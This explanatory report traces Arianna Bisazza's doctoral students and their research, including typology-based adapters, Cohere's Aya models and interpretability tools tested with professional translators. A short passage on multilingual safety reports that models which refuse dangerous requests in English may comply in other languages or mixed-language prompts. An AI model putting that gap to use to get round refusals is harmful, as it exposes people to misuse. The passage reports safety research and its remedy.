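# Arianna Bisazza's doctoral students and the spread of their research lines

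## Whom has Bisazza supervised, and in what role?

Arianna Bisazza is an associate professor at the University of Groningen. She works on machine translation, multilingual language models, and interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its output. She founded the Groningen research group InCLow, which includes her current doctoral students. According to her profile on the group's website, *Arianna Bisazza*, the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds her own research through a Vidi, a personal grant for mid-career researchers. She also takes part in two national consortia: InDeep, on interpreting deep-learning models of language, speech and music, and LESSEN, on chat systems that have little data to learn from. She and Tessa Verhoef of Leiden University co-supervise two doctoral students on grants from the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese state body that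 pays for study abroad.

Some of Bisazza's students took their degrees outside Groningen because of her earlier posts. According to Leiden University's *Arianna Bisazza*, she received her doctorate from the University of Trento in 2013, and she worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy and at the University of Amsterdam before she joined Leiden's computer science institute. After she had moved to Groningen, Amsterdam and Leiden each awarded a doctorate for which she was one of the formal supervisors.

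### Basic concepts

Neural machine translation is translation by a neural network that has learned from pairs of sentences in two languages. The network takes a source sentence and produces the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the translation so far. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words of the human translation more probable. The network is given no dictionary or grammar, so it has to learn the meaning of an ambiguous word from the contexts in its training data. Fadaee (2020), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation*, repeats an example of how this fails. The German word *Anlagen* can mean financial assets or industrial plants. In a sentence that used the word twice,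 a German-English system translated it correctly the first time but not the second, and so compared the riskiness of hedge fund assets with that of "traditional plants".

A multilingual model is trained on many languages, which share its parameters. Sharing lets the model apply what it has learned in other languages to one with few texts, but the languages also interfere with one another, and the model has limited capacity to divide among them. In *UDapter*, Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues use the field's name for this problem, the "curse of multilinguality".

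Low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data to train on, stand to gain the most from sharing. Labelled data are texts to which people have added the information a system should learn to produce, such as the grammatical role of each word. A language with millions of speakers can still be low-resource. Edman (2024) points out in *The Little Data That Could* that translation, spelling correction and question answering typically need a lot of data, and that many of the world's languages don't have enough.

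Interpretability research addresses the opposite problem, that a network may have learned a great deal but nobody can tell what. Sarti (2025), in *From Insights to Impact*, describes the aim as looking inside the "black box" of translation models to understand how they make decisions. Feature attribution, one common tool, scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In the hedge fund sentence, the output to explain would be the wrong word "plants", and the method would score every German word and every English word already written. Some methods measure how quickly the probability of "plants" changes when the numerical representation of an input word shifts slightly. Others remove or mask a word and record how far the probability falls. A low score for the hedge fund compound would suggest that the network had made little use of the word that should have determined the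 translation. Different methods can rank the words of the same sentence differently, so researchers have to test attribution methods as well as apply them.

### How Dutch doctoral supervision works

A Dutch doctoral candidate has at least two formal supervisors. The promotor leads the supervision and must hold the *ius promovendi*, the legal right to bring a candidate to the degree. All full professors hold this right, and some universities extend it to selected associate professors. The co-promotor shares the supervision and usually lacks the right. English-language records generally translate the titles as "supervisor" and "co-supervisor", so readers can easily miss that they are legal roles.

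Under the University of Groningen's *PhD Regulations* (2026), a supervision team normally has two or three members, with a fourth allowed in special cases such as joint or interdisciplinary doctorates. The primary promotor must belong to the university and, as a rule, to the faculty where the candidate does the research. A co-promotor is an assistant or associate professor with a doctorate, appointed to assist. Co-promotors must be appointed early enough to provide "a substantial amount of supervision", and the candidate must print their names on the back of the title page. Promotors and co-promotors share responsibility for the quality of the research and for approving the finished thesis, so a co-promotor at Groningen is a full supervisor.

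Groningen also bars anyone who holds the *ius promovendi* from serving as co-promotor, so a supervisor's title depends on their rights and is little indication of who met the candidate every week. Practice elsewhere is looser. In *Group*, a web page about her students, the Dutch associate professor Rianne de Heide explains that she holds the right but is co-promotor of one candidate because a colleague is the main supervisor. She is promotor of another candidate and guides the writing of his thesis, although she had no part in his research projects. In a separate note on the right, the University of Groningen allows its associate professors to act as second or third supervisors at other universities, once those universities have included this in their own regulations.

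Co-authoring a paper with a doctoral researcher requires no appointment and is not a supervisory role. Neither is membership of the committee that assesses the thesis after the supervisors have approved it. Bisazza was only a committee member for the Amsterdam doctorate of Stap (2025), although a quick search for her name would also bring up that thesis.

### The doctoral places and the money behind them

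In the Netherlands a doctoral place on a research grant is usually a job. Bisazza coordinates the Vidi project "Polyglot Machines: Human-like Learning of Morphologically Rich Languages". Morphologically rich languages express much of their grammar through the forms of words. In AcademicTransfer's *PhD in Low-Resource Natural Language Processing & Computational Modeling*, Groningen advertised a salaried four-year post on the project from September 2024. The first contract was for twelve months, with an assessment after six, and the post included some teaching from the second year on. The successful candidate was to improve language models for low-resource languages by using what is known about how children learn to speak.

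Francesca Padovani's work fits that description closely. She is a doctoral student at InCLow who studies how infants learn language and whether adults' speech to children can help train language models, according to her InCLow profile, *Francesca Padovani*. The profile does not list her supervisors or mention the Vidi grant. Bisazza very likely supervises her, because Padovani belongs to Bisazza's group and her subject matches the vacancy, but Bisazza's formal role is undocumented, and Groningen's rules require at least one other person on the supervisory team.

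The consortium money is easier to trace. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) acknowledges NWO support for Gabriele Sarti, Grzegorz Chrupała and Bisazza under the same InDeep grant. The record of Sarti's doctorate lists Chrupała and Bisazza as his supervisors. Jirui Qi belongs to LESSEN. He studies multilingual language models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents found by a search, and his supervisors are Bisazza and Raquel Fernández, according to InCLow's *Jirui Qi*. He began in April 2023. The group's website still listed him as a doctoral student in 2026, and there is no record of a defence.

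Yuchen Lian held one of the China Scholarship Council grants. She came to Leiden in September 2019 through a joint doctoral programme with Xi'an Jiaotong University, and Lian (2025), *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning*, acknowledges the Council's support beside the list of her supervisors. The second student whom Bisazza shares with Verhoef is almost certainly Yuqing Zhang. InCLow's *Yuqing Zhang* names Bisazza, Verhoef and Gertjan van Noord, a professor at Groningen, as supervisors of her research on artificial agents that develop a means of communication. Her CV lists both Groningen and Leiden as her universities from 2022. Neither document mentions the scholarship, so the identification rests on her supervisors and subject. Bisazza describes the two scholarship projects as simulations of how people learn and change language, which also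 describes Zhang's project.

### The formal record

The table lists the evidence for each person, with completed doctorates first. It uses the Dutch title where a thesis or university record gives the formal role, and "supervisor" where the only evidence is a personal or group web page.

| Researcher | University | Thesis, or subject of current research | Defence | Supervisors | Bisazza's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
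| Marzieh Fadaee | Amsterdam | *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* | 10 November 2020 | Christof Monz (promotor), Bisazza (co-promotor) | Co-promotor |
| Ahmet Üstün | Groningen | Title not in the university's list | 2023, exact date not given | Bisazza, Gosse Bouma, Gertjan van Noord | Supervisor, formal title unknown |
| Lukas Edman | Groningen | *The Little Data That Could: Making the Most of Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* | 15 February 2024 | Van Noord (promotor), Antonio Toral (co-promotor) | None; co-author |
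| Gabriele Sarti | Groningen | *From Insights to Impact: Actionable Interpretability for Neural Machine Translation* | 11 December 2025 | Bisazza and Malvina Nissim (promotors), Grzegorz Chrupała (co-promotor) | Promotor |
| Yuchen Lian | Leiden | *Emergence of Linguistic Universals in Neural Agents via Artificial Language Learning and Communication* | 12 December 2025 | Aske Plaat (promotor), Verhoef and Bisazza (co-promotors) | Co-promotor |
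| Jirui Qi | Groningen | Retrieval-augmented generation and multilingual models | None recorded | Bisazza, Raquel Fernández | Supervisor |
| Yuqing Zhang | Groningen and Leiden | "Simulating the Emergence of Linguistic Structure Using Neural Agents" | None recorded | Bisazza, Verhoef, van Noord | Supervisor |
| Francesca Padovani | Groningen | Language acquisition and language models | None recorded | Not named | Probably supervisor |

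Of the completed doctorates, Üstün's is the least well documented. He started at Groningen in November 2018. In a CV from around the end of 2019, he names only Bouma and van Noord as his supervisors, but on his later web page he lists Bisazza first, followed by the other two. She probably joined the team after he had begun, and no later than 2020, when a conference accepted the first UDapter paper, which he wrote with all three of them. The only evidence for the degree is the line "Ahmet Ustun 2023" in the University of Groningen's *Completed Dissertations*. The university last changed that list on 13 April 2023, so he must have finished by then. Van Noord was already a full professor and was probably the promotor. There is no reason to doubt that Bisazza supervised Üstün, but it is unclear whether she was a second promotor or a co-promotor.

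Fadaee's formal supervision is clear, and her acknowledgements give some account of the work as well. She thanks Monz for taking her on and teaching her how to approach new areas of research. She thanks Bisazza for guidance, for questioning what Fadaee took for granted, and for being at her side in discussions with Monz. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but these describe someone who took part in the research. Monz was nonetheless the promotor, and Fadaee was a doctoral student in Amsterdam throughout, so it would be wrong to call her a product of the Groningen group.

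Sarti and Lian defended their theses on consecutive days in December 2025, with Bisazza as promotor for Sarti and co-promotor for Lian. Groningen reserves the role of promotor for holders of the *ius promovendi*, so she must have had that right when Sarti took his degree. For Lian's doctorate at Leiden, she was an outside supervisor on a team headed by a Leiden professor, and the Leiden computer science institute's entry for Lian lists Bisazza as "third supervisor". That label probably means she had a smaller share than in Sarti's doctorate, but she was still a supervisor rather than just a co-author, since the thesis's title page gives her the same rank as Verhoef.

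Edman co-wrote papers with Bisazza but was not her doctoral student. The university's record of his thesis lists only van Noord and Toral as supervisors. He is the person most easily mistaken for one of her students, because he also took his doctorate at Groningen, worked on low-resource languages and had a promotor, van Noord, who also supervised Üstün.

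## How did the work on multilingual models lead to Cohere?

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) at Facebook named the curse of multilinguality, the competition between languages that share a model, and measured it in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested how well each model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text. Beyond 15, performance fell across all the languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Widening the network made up for the loss at 30 languages but not at 100.

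A bigger model therefore only partly solves the curse of multilinguality, and it takes a lot of compute. Üstün's stated aim as a doctoral student was to find efficient ways to adapt multilingual models to low-resource languages without incurring the curse.

### UDapter

UDapter, which Üstün and his three supervisors published in 2020, is a dependency parser. For each word in a sentence, the parser finds the word that it depends on and labels the relation. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" depends on "chased" as its subject. Parsers learn this from treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have annotated, but many languages have only a tiny treebank or none.

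The parser is built on multilingual BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Üstün and colleagues froze that model's parameters and inserted adapters, small trainable modules, into its layers. An adapter takes the list of numbers that represents a word at that point in the network, compresses it, applies a simple non-linear function, expands it back to its original length and adds the result to the original list. In symbols, A(z) = U f(Dz) + z, where z is the word's representation, f is the non-linear function, and D and U, the only parts that change in training, are the matrices that compress and expand the representation.

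An ordinary adapter has the same D and U for every language. UDapter calculates them separately for each language from 289 features of its grammar and sounds: 103 on syntax, such as the order of verb and object, 28 on the sound system and 158 on which speech sounds the language has. The values come from URIEL, a database that covers 3,718 languages. Where linguists had not recorded a value, URIEL's compilers estimated it from languages that are related, nearby or similar. A small neural network condenses the 289 features into 32 numbers, called the language embedding. A parameter generator then multiplies the embedding by a large matrix to produce every entry of D and U and the weights of the final layer, which identifies the relations between words.

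All languages share that matrix and the small network, and training on treebanks adjusts both. Languages with similar descriptions tend to get similar adapters. For a language without a treebank, researchers can look up its features and run them through the two trained components to get an adapter, without any annotated sentences. This is called zero-shot parsing.

Üstün and colleagues trained UDapter on 13 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Finnish and Chinese, and tested it on those and 30 others for which it had no training data. They measured the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right connection and the right label. On the 13 training languages, UDapter scored 87.3. A comparable multilingual parser with no adaptation scored 83.0, and the same parser trained on each language separately scored 86.0. Training one parser on all 13 languages therefore lowered accuracy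 when there was no adaptation, and UDapter more than made up the loss.

The zero-shot results are much less impressive. The parser averaged 36.5 over the 30 languages, getting nearly two words in three wrong, compared with 35.3 for the unadapted parser. (The paper also gives that baseline as 36.3, but elsewhere it reports a gain of 1.2 points, which fits the lower figure.) Results varied by language, with Tagalog rising from 62.7 to 69.5 and Marathi falling from 46.4 to 44.4.

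Typology, the systematic description of how languages differ, was nonetheless essential to the design. In one experiment the team removed the typological features, let the model learn an embedding for each training language from scratch, and gave every new language the average of those embeddings. The score on the training languages hardly changed, but the zero-shot score fell sharply to 9.0. This comparison overstates the power of typology. A parser that builds its weights from an embedding needs a good one for each new language, and an average is a poor guide to any particular language. The typological features supply a good embedding, but the unadapted parser did almost as well without one.

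### Beyond parsing

In the same year, Üstün, Bisazza and their two colleagues tested whether the method would work for sequence labelling, in which a model attaches a label to each word (*Is Typology-Based Adaptation Effective for Multilingual Sequence Labelling?*, 2020). They tried part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on), morphological tagging (case, tense, number) and named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the unadapted model first and UDapter second.

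| Task | 13 training languages | Languages without training data |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 95.9 → 96.8 | 58.0 → 58.4 |
| Morphological tagging | 95.9 → 97.3 | 44.4 → 44.3 |
| Named-entity recognition | 88.3 → 89.9 | 67.4 → 65.6 |

UDapter improved every task in the languages it had trained on. In new languages it made little difference to the two grammatical tasks and worsened the third, recognising names, with the score in Kazakh falling from 72.4 to 65.4. The authors suggest that finding names depends on knowledge of individual words, which a description of grammar can't provide. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation tentatively, in a short paper on work in progress. In a later journal version of UDapter, which also learns to predict missing typological features, Üstün and colleagues still claim to improve sequence labelling only for high-resource languages.

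*Hyper-X*, by Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues (2022), extends the idea to tasks. One network generates each adapter from embeddings of the task, the language and the layer where the adapter goes. If the training data include part-of-speech labels for Turkish and name labels for Arabic, the network can produce an adapter for finding names in Turkish. Hyper-X learns its language embeddings in training, partly by filling in masked words in Wikipedia articles, instead of using the typological database. The team tested it on 16 languages against MAD-X, a method that trains a separate adapter for each language. With training data from a mixture of languages, the two tied at recognising names, and MAD-X was slightly better at tagging parts of speech (69.0 against 67.9). Training took 116 hours for MAD-X and 18 for Hyper-X.

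### Fadaee's work on training data

In her thesis, Fadaee addressed data scarcity by studying the data itself. She asked what translation models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and whether better contexts would help them learn more. Rare words are difficult because one or two training sentences provide little information for translating a word in a new sentence.

One of Fadaee's methods, first published with Bisazza and Monz in 2017, creates new training sentences for rare words. It uses language models to find places in existing sentences where a rare word would fit, then swaps the word in and changes the corresponding word in the translation. In "she parked the car outside", for instance, "hearse" could replace "car". Fadaee tested the method on English and German, using a reduced set of training data to simulate a shortage. It raised BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap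 with a human translation, by up to 2.9 points over the same system without the extra sentences. However, the method needs decent language models and a way to match words across the two languages, and a language that is really short of text may have neither.

### Aya

Both researchers later joined the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. According to the lab, it started in June 2022 as Cohere For AI and became Cohere Labs in April 2025. Fadaee joined in early 2023 from Zeta Alpha, a Dutch start-up where she had led research on language processing. Üstün was there by 2024, when the lab released Aya, a model that follows instructions in 101 languages. He is the first author of the Aya paper, and Fadaee is a co-author.

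In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) started from mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters already trained on text in the same 101 languages. They trained it further on pairs of requests and suitable answers. Such pairs were scarce outside English, so the team assembled 203 million of them. Nearly 3,000 volunteers in 110 countries wrote or corrected about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. The rest came mostly from recasting existing datasets as instructions and machine-translating English material.

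The training run was limited to about 25 million examples, so the proportions mattered. In the final version, 70% of the examples came from the machine-translated sources and 10% from the volunteers. The team also tried raising the volunteers' share to 25%, which generally gave the weakest results of the three mixtures tested. They attribute this to repetition, since at that share the model trained on each volunteer's example more than 30 times.

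The team compared Aya with several open multilingual models. The closest was mT0, which has the same base model but covers only 46 languages. On four tests of reasoning and comprehension that the training data left out, Aya averaged 73.9% and mT0 72.9%. BLOOMZ, which covers 46 languages and has 176 billion parameters, averaged 65.5%. As a control, the team also trained mT5 on an extended version of mT0's data that covered all 101 of Aya's languages. The resulting model, mT0x, averaged only 65.8%.

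Most of the fall from mT0 to mT0x must have come from the data used to add languages rather than from the curse of multilinguality, because Aya has the same size and languages as mT0x and shows no such fall. Model size still mattered. A version of Aya with 1.2 billion parameters scored 45.9%, and Aya's developers suspected that even 13 billion were too few for 101 languages.

Those four tests cover at most 15 languages each, most of them fairly well resourced. The translation test covered 93 languages, so it is a better guide to the rest, and its low-resource languages gained most over mT0x. Professional annotators in seven languages also preferred Aya's answers to those of mT0 and mT0x, with an average win rate of 77%. They still complained of repetition, factual errors and, particularly in Russian and Serbian, bad grammar.

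Aya has the same goal as UDapter but uses no adapters, language embeddings or typological features. One set of parameters serves all 101 languages, and the team managed competition between the languages by adjusting the training mixture. In this respect Aya is closer to Fadaee's thesis than to Üstün's own research, though the resemblance is loose, since by 2024 many groups trained their models on translated or synthetic text.

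### What followed Aya

Cohere's next model in the series, Aya 23, also appeared in 2024 and covered only 23 languages. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the developers had concluded that so many languages were hurting performance. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), which tests models on the vocabulary of many languages, lists Aya 23 as better than the first Aya on all 23. Aya 23 also has a different architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shorter list of languages alone. Aya Expanse and Aya Vision came next.

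Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, returned to broader coverage with a much smaller model. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Tiny Aya* that it has 3.35 billion parameters and covers 70 languages. BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu* explains that Cohere published a general version and three regional ones, which are strongest respectively in the languages of Africa and West Asia, of South Asia, and of Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Each regional version is a separate copy of the model, which gives a group of languages some parameters of its own. UDapter did this more finely, with a small adapter for each language. There is no sign that one design came from the other.

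Cohere's documentation for *Tiny Aya* advertises balanced performance across languages. However, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), an outside test of models with up to 9 billion parameters, found Tiny Aya strongly skewed towards the best-resourced languages and weaker than its rivals on those with low or medium resources. Some of those rivals are more than twice its size. The test also includes languages, such as Apurinã from the Brazilian Amazon, that are unlikely to be among Tiny Aya's 70.

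Other researchers already build on the model. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) used the base version for experiments on reasoning in different languages, after extending the length of text the model can handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cohere's lab has released its own reasoning version, which covers English and 44 other languages. According to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*, the reasoning examples in its training data are in English.

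### The multilingual divide and safety

In 2025 Üstün and Fadaee co-wrote *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, an overview for researchers and policymakers, with Aidan Peppin and other colleagues at Cohere. It argues that language models are less capable and less safe outside a handful of dominant languages, and that concentrating safety work on English leaves everyone at risk. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in another language. The paper recommends that governments and funders support multilingual datasets and research, and that developers be more open about how their models perform in each language.

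Üstün and colleagues found with human judges that, before any safety training, Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of malicious requests, whether they were in English, Arabic or Hindi. After they trained it on examples of refusals in many languages, the rates fell to between 4% and 11%, with Hindi the highest. The drop in all three languages supports the paper's call for multilingual data, although the human judges covered only those languages and the requests tested only deliberate misuse. The extra training also lowered Aya's scores on ordinary benchmarks by up to 3.2 points.

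Testing one language at a time may miss part of the problem. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), a survey of what outside developers have built with the model, reports that safety behaviour changes sharply when a prompt mixes languages.

### How the two researchers came to Cohere

Fadaee succeeded Sara Hooker as head of the lab in 2025. She had been a senior research scientist there and then, from January of that year, a staff research scientist, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. The March 2026 Tiny Aya report, by Salamanca and colleagues, lists both her and Üstün as authors. This is weak evidence that they still worked at Cohere, because the list also includes Hooker, whom BetaKit had called the lab's former head a month earlier. Neither researcher's post is confirmed for December 2026.

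There is little evidence that Bisazza's supervision led both Fadaee and Üstün to Cohere and so to Aya. Fadaee spent time at a start-up between her doctorate and Cohere. Üstün had another connection to the company. From January to June 2021 he was an intern at NAVER LABS Europe, where he records working on adapters for translation without paired sentences under Alexandre Bérard, Laurent Besacier and Matthias Gallé. The four published a paper on the subject that year, with no co-author from Groningen, and Gallé later worked at Cohere. Sebastian Ruder, who co-wrote Hyper-X while at Google, was also one of many co-authors on the Aya dataset paper. Fadaee joined Cohere at about the time Üstün was finishing his doctorate, so she could have been his link to the company.

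There is no record of who recruited Üstün, and he is at least as likely to have come to Cohere through Gallé as through Bisazza. Bisazza's influence on his research is easier to establish, since she co-wrote UDapter, the sequence-labelling study and Hyper-X, as well as a study of translating languages with free word order. But Aya did not use the method of those papers, and Facebook's researchers had already named the problem the papers addressed.

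## How did Sarti make interpretability useful to translators?

Gabriele Sarti's doctorate belongs to Bisazza's other line of research, interpretability. Researchers in this field mostly want to understand models better, and the people who use the models rarely benefit. In his 2025 thesis, Sarti set out to test whether knowledge of a translation model's internals helps the people who work with it. He later told the Bau Lab, the research group he joined in 2026, that he wanted to help users make more informed choices, such as whether a translation needs correcting.

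Making interpretability useful to translators had been the plan since early in Sarti's doctorate. In *InDeep × NMT*, Sarti and Bisazza (2022) proposed new tools for attribution, error analysis and control of a model's output. They also proposed field studies with professional translators to measure gains in the efficiency and enjoyability of post-editing (correcting machine translations by hand). The tools worked reasonably well, but the gains for translators were much smaller than hoped.

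### Inseq

Sarti is the main developer of Inseq, according to InCLow. Inseq is an open-source Python library that applies feature attribution to models that generate text. Most earlier attribution software dealt with classifiers, which give a single answer, such as whether a review is positive or negative. For a translation, the software has to repeat the attribution for each new word.

An Inseq user specifies a model, an attribution method and a text in about three lines of code. Inseq returns a table with a column for each word the model produced and a row for each word that could have influenced it, including the earlier words of the translation. Each cell holds an importance score, and an extra row gives the probability of each word produced.

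Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) tried *Inseq* on a model that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", changing "her" to "his" (*zijn*). The model gave *zijn* a probability of 65%. The English word "teacher" had hardly any influence on it (0.03), but *leraar*, which means a male teacher, had more (0.13). When the researchers replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, the probability of *haar* (her) rose by 20 percentage points, so the model's choice of noun had helped to produce the wrong pronoun. The English "her" had the highest score, 0.21, even though the model mistranslated it, so a high score shows that a word influenced the translation but not that the model used it correctly.

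The same team looked for gender bias in translation from Turkish, which has one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ..." ("He/she is a ..."), and the model translated the pronoun as "she" for only five. With two of three attribution methods, the occupation tended to matter more to the choice of pronoun when one sex dominated that occupation in US labour statistics, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.25). With the third method, the correlation was not significant.

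### PECoRe

For a long text, Inseq's table contains thousands of scores, most of them uninteresting. PECoRe, which Sarti and his three supervisors introduced in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, narrows the search to words that depend on earlier sentences. In his talk to the Bau Lab, Sarti illustrated it with "I moved the table. It was very heavy." In French the second sentence should begin with *Elle*, because *table* is feminine. Without the first sentence, a model can't determine the gender and will probably write the masculine *Il*.

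The first step finds the words that depend on context. The model translates the sentence with the context present. PECoRe then removes the context, keeps the translation fixed and recalculates the probabilities at each position. This gives two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary, P_ctx with the context and P_no-ctx without it. The best measure of the difference between them was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

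D(P_ctx ‖ P_no-ctx) = Σ P_ctx(v) × log [P_ctx(v) / P_no-ctx(v)]

The sum runs over every entry v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the context makes no difference, and it grows as the context shifts the probabilities. Suppose that *Elle* and *Il* are the only options, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the context, and 0.2 and 0.8 without it. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125, or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. The divergence would be close to zero for *était* ("was"), which the model would write with or without the context. It should also be low for *lourde* ("heavy"), although that word is also feminine, because the model has already written *Elle* by then. PECoRe selects the words that score well above the sentence's average.

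The second step looks for the words in the context that led the model to write *Elle* instead of *Il*, which it would have written without the context. PECoRe measures how sensitive the difference between the two distributions is to each word of the context. If the model has used the context sensibly, "table" should score highly and "moved" should not. The output is a list of pairs, such as *Elle* and "table".

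Sarti and his supervisors tested PECoRe on English-French models that they had trained to use up to four preceding sentences. On a set of film and television subtitles, this training raised one model's share of correct pronouns from 16% to 83%. However, the model needed the context to get the pronoun right in only 58% of the translations. In another 25%, it would have been right without the context, apparently through habits such as defaulting to the masculine. A simple accuracy test would have counted those cases as successful use of context. PECoRe's second step was less dependable than this suggests, because its agreement with clues that people had marked varied widely from sentence to sentence.

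The team then ran PECoRe on ordinary English texts without human labels and found two different kinds of errors. In one passage, a mob of market women forces a king and a Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and in the next sentence "they" travel in a carriage. French uses the masculine *ils* for a mixed group, and the model wrote *ils* without context. With context, it wrote the feminine *elles*, which PECoRe traced to the market women. Another model made an error that researchers would hardly have thought to build a test for, turning the match score 26-00 into "26:00" because the previous sentence gave a starting time of 10:00.

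Attribution scores alone don't prove that the market women caused the error. In his talk, Sarti described such scores as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). He also conceded that comparing the scores with human judgements assumes the model works as a person would. PECoRe later became the basis of MIRAGE, a method for citing sources in generated answers.

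### DivEMT

The thesis includes two studies with professional translators, neither of which had them use Inseq or PECoRe. The first, *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), measured how much machine translation helps translators. Eighteen translators, three for each of six languages, worked on the same 112 short English documents. They translated some from scratch, corrected Google Translate's output for others, and corrected output from the open model mBART-50 for the rest. The order varied so that each document went through all three procedures in every language, and software recorded keystrokes and pauses. The table gives the median gain in speed over translating from scratch.

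| Target language | Correcting Google Translate | Correcting mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +119% | +61% |
| Italian | +96% | +95% |
| Arabic | +84% | +10% |
| Ukrainian | +71% | +14% |
| Turkish | +34% | +12% |
| Vietnamese | +32% | +23% |

Post-editing was faster in every language, but the gain varied widely. In his summary of the thesis, Sarti names similarity to English as a key factor. That fits the mBART-50 results, which are the fairer comparison because the model had similar amounts of training data for all six languages. It fits the Google results less well, since Arabic gained 84%. The DivEMT team acknowledged that six languages are too few to isolate the cause.

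Sarti also concludes that automatic quality scores are a poor guide to how much time translators save. Google's BLEU score was highest for Vietnamese, where translators saved the least time, and lowest for Dutch, where they saved the most. Within each language, however, the system with the higher score always saved more time. The scores can help to choose between two very different systems for the same language, but they don't predict the benefit for another language. The study did not assess the quality of the finished translations. Four of the 18 translators thought that post-editing had slowed them down, although the recordings showed that it made all of them faster.

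### QE4PE

The second study tested a signal from inside the model. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues examined whether highlighting likely errors helps post-editors. They recruited 42 professionals, half for English-Italian and half for English-Dutch. For each language pair, three people edited the texts in advance, twelve did the main task and six judged the results. The main comparison therefore included 24 translators, with only three per highlight type in each language pair.

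The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts. One group saw no highlights. A second saw near-ideal highlights, which marked the words that at least two of the three advance editors had changed. A third saw highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked. The fourth saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers measured this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the model ten times on the same translation and randomly switching off parts of the network each time. They highlighted the words whose probability varied most between runs.

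Highlights did help with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 in the texts, for example by negating a statement or changing a number, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than those without. Sarti's thesis summary describes this as a 15–20% reduction in critical errors, which is a slightly different measure and makes a result about 13 planted errors sound more general than it is.

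Other benefits were hard to find. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster, and overall quality ratings differed little. When the researchers counted the remaining errors more closely, they found fewer with the near-ideal highlights, but mainly in Italian. Italian translators who saw highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them changed a third less. Highlights may prompt edits as well as point to errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers checked where translators who had seen no highlights made their edits. In Italian, these translators were 2.75 times as likely to edit text that would have been highlighted for uncertainty as text that wouldn't, and in Dutch they were 1.8 times as likely. For random highlights, the ratios were about 1.2.

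The translators were unimpressed, even by the near-ideal highlights. Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the planted errors suggest they had. Several called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Sarti's summary also mentions greater mental effort, but the evidence for this is indirect, coming from such comments and from longer editing times where more of the text was highlighted. In a separate summary for the university's records, Sarti writes that highlighting helps translators "work more efficiently while maintaining quality", but QE4PE does not support the claim about efficiency.

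### What does this mean for interpretability?

The result is partly encouraging. The uncertainty measure predicted the translators' edits about as well as XCOMET, and only the uncertainty measure highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages. It needs only the translation model itself, whereas the version of XCOMET in the study has 10.7 billion parameters and learned from human annotations, so a signal from inside the model can replace one that is expensive to train.

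If near-ideal highlights bring so little benefit, a more accurate signal from the model's internals probably won't bring much more. Uncertainty highlights also show where a translation may be wrong but not why, so the translator still has to work out the problem. Sarti and colleagues suggest adding proposed corrections to justify the highlights. A PECoRe-style explanation, which would point from *elles* to the market women, might be more useful, but the thesis has no user study of that. QE4PE had three translators per group, so it could also have missed moderate differences between types of highlight.

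*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 measures for detecting translation errors across 12 translation directions, without testing them on translators at work. Ten needed no labelled errors and drew on the translation model's output probabilities, its intermediate layers or its attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words. The table gives average precision for some of these measures on the texts from the two user studies. This score is higher the more consistently a measure ranks words with errors above correct ones.

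| Measure | DivEMT texts | QE4PE texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Spread of attention (average) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Spread of output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Variation under Monte Carlo dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| XCOMET, standard | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET, with confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Human editors (average) | – | 0.28 |

The dropout measure slightly outperformed standard XCOMET, which marks each word as right or wrong. XCOMET did much better when the researchers used its degree of confidence instead, so the thesis summary overstates the result in saying that the dropout measure matches the best trained systems. Attention was barely better than chance, and measures from the intermediate layers did no better than the best measures based on output probabilities. The dropout measure also takes a lot of computing, and the team couldn't apply it to Cohere's Aya 23,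 whose layers have no dropout.

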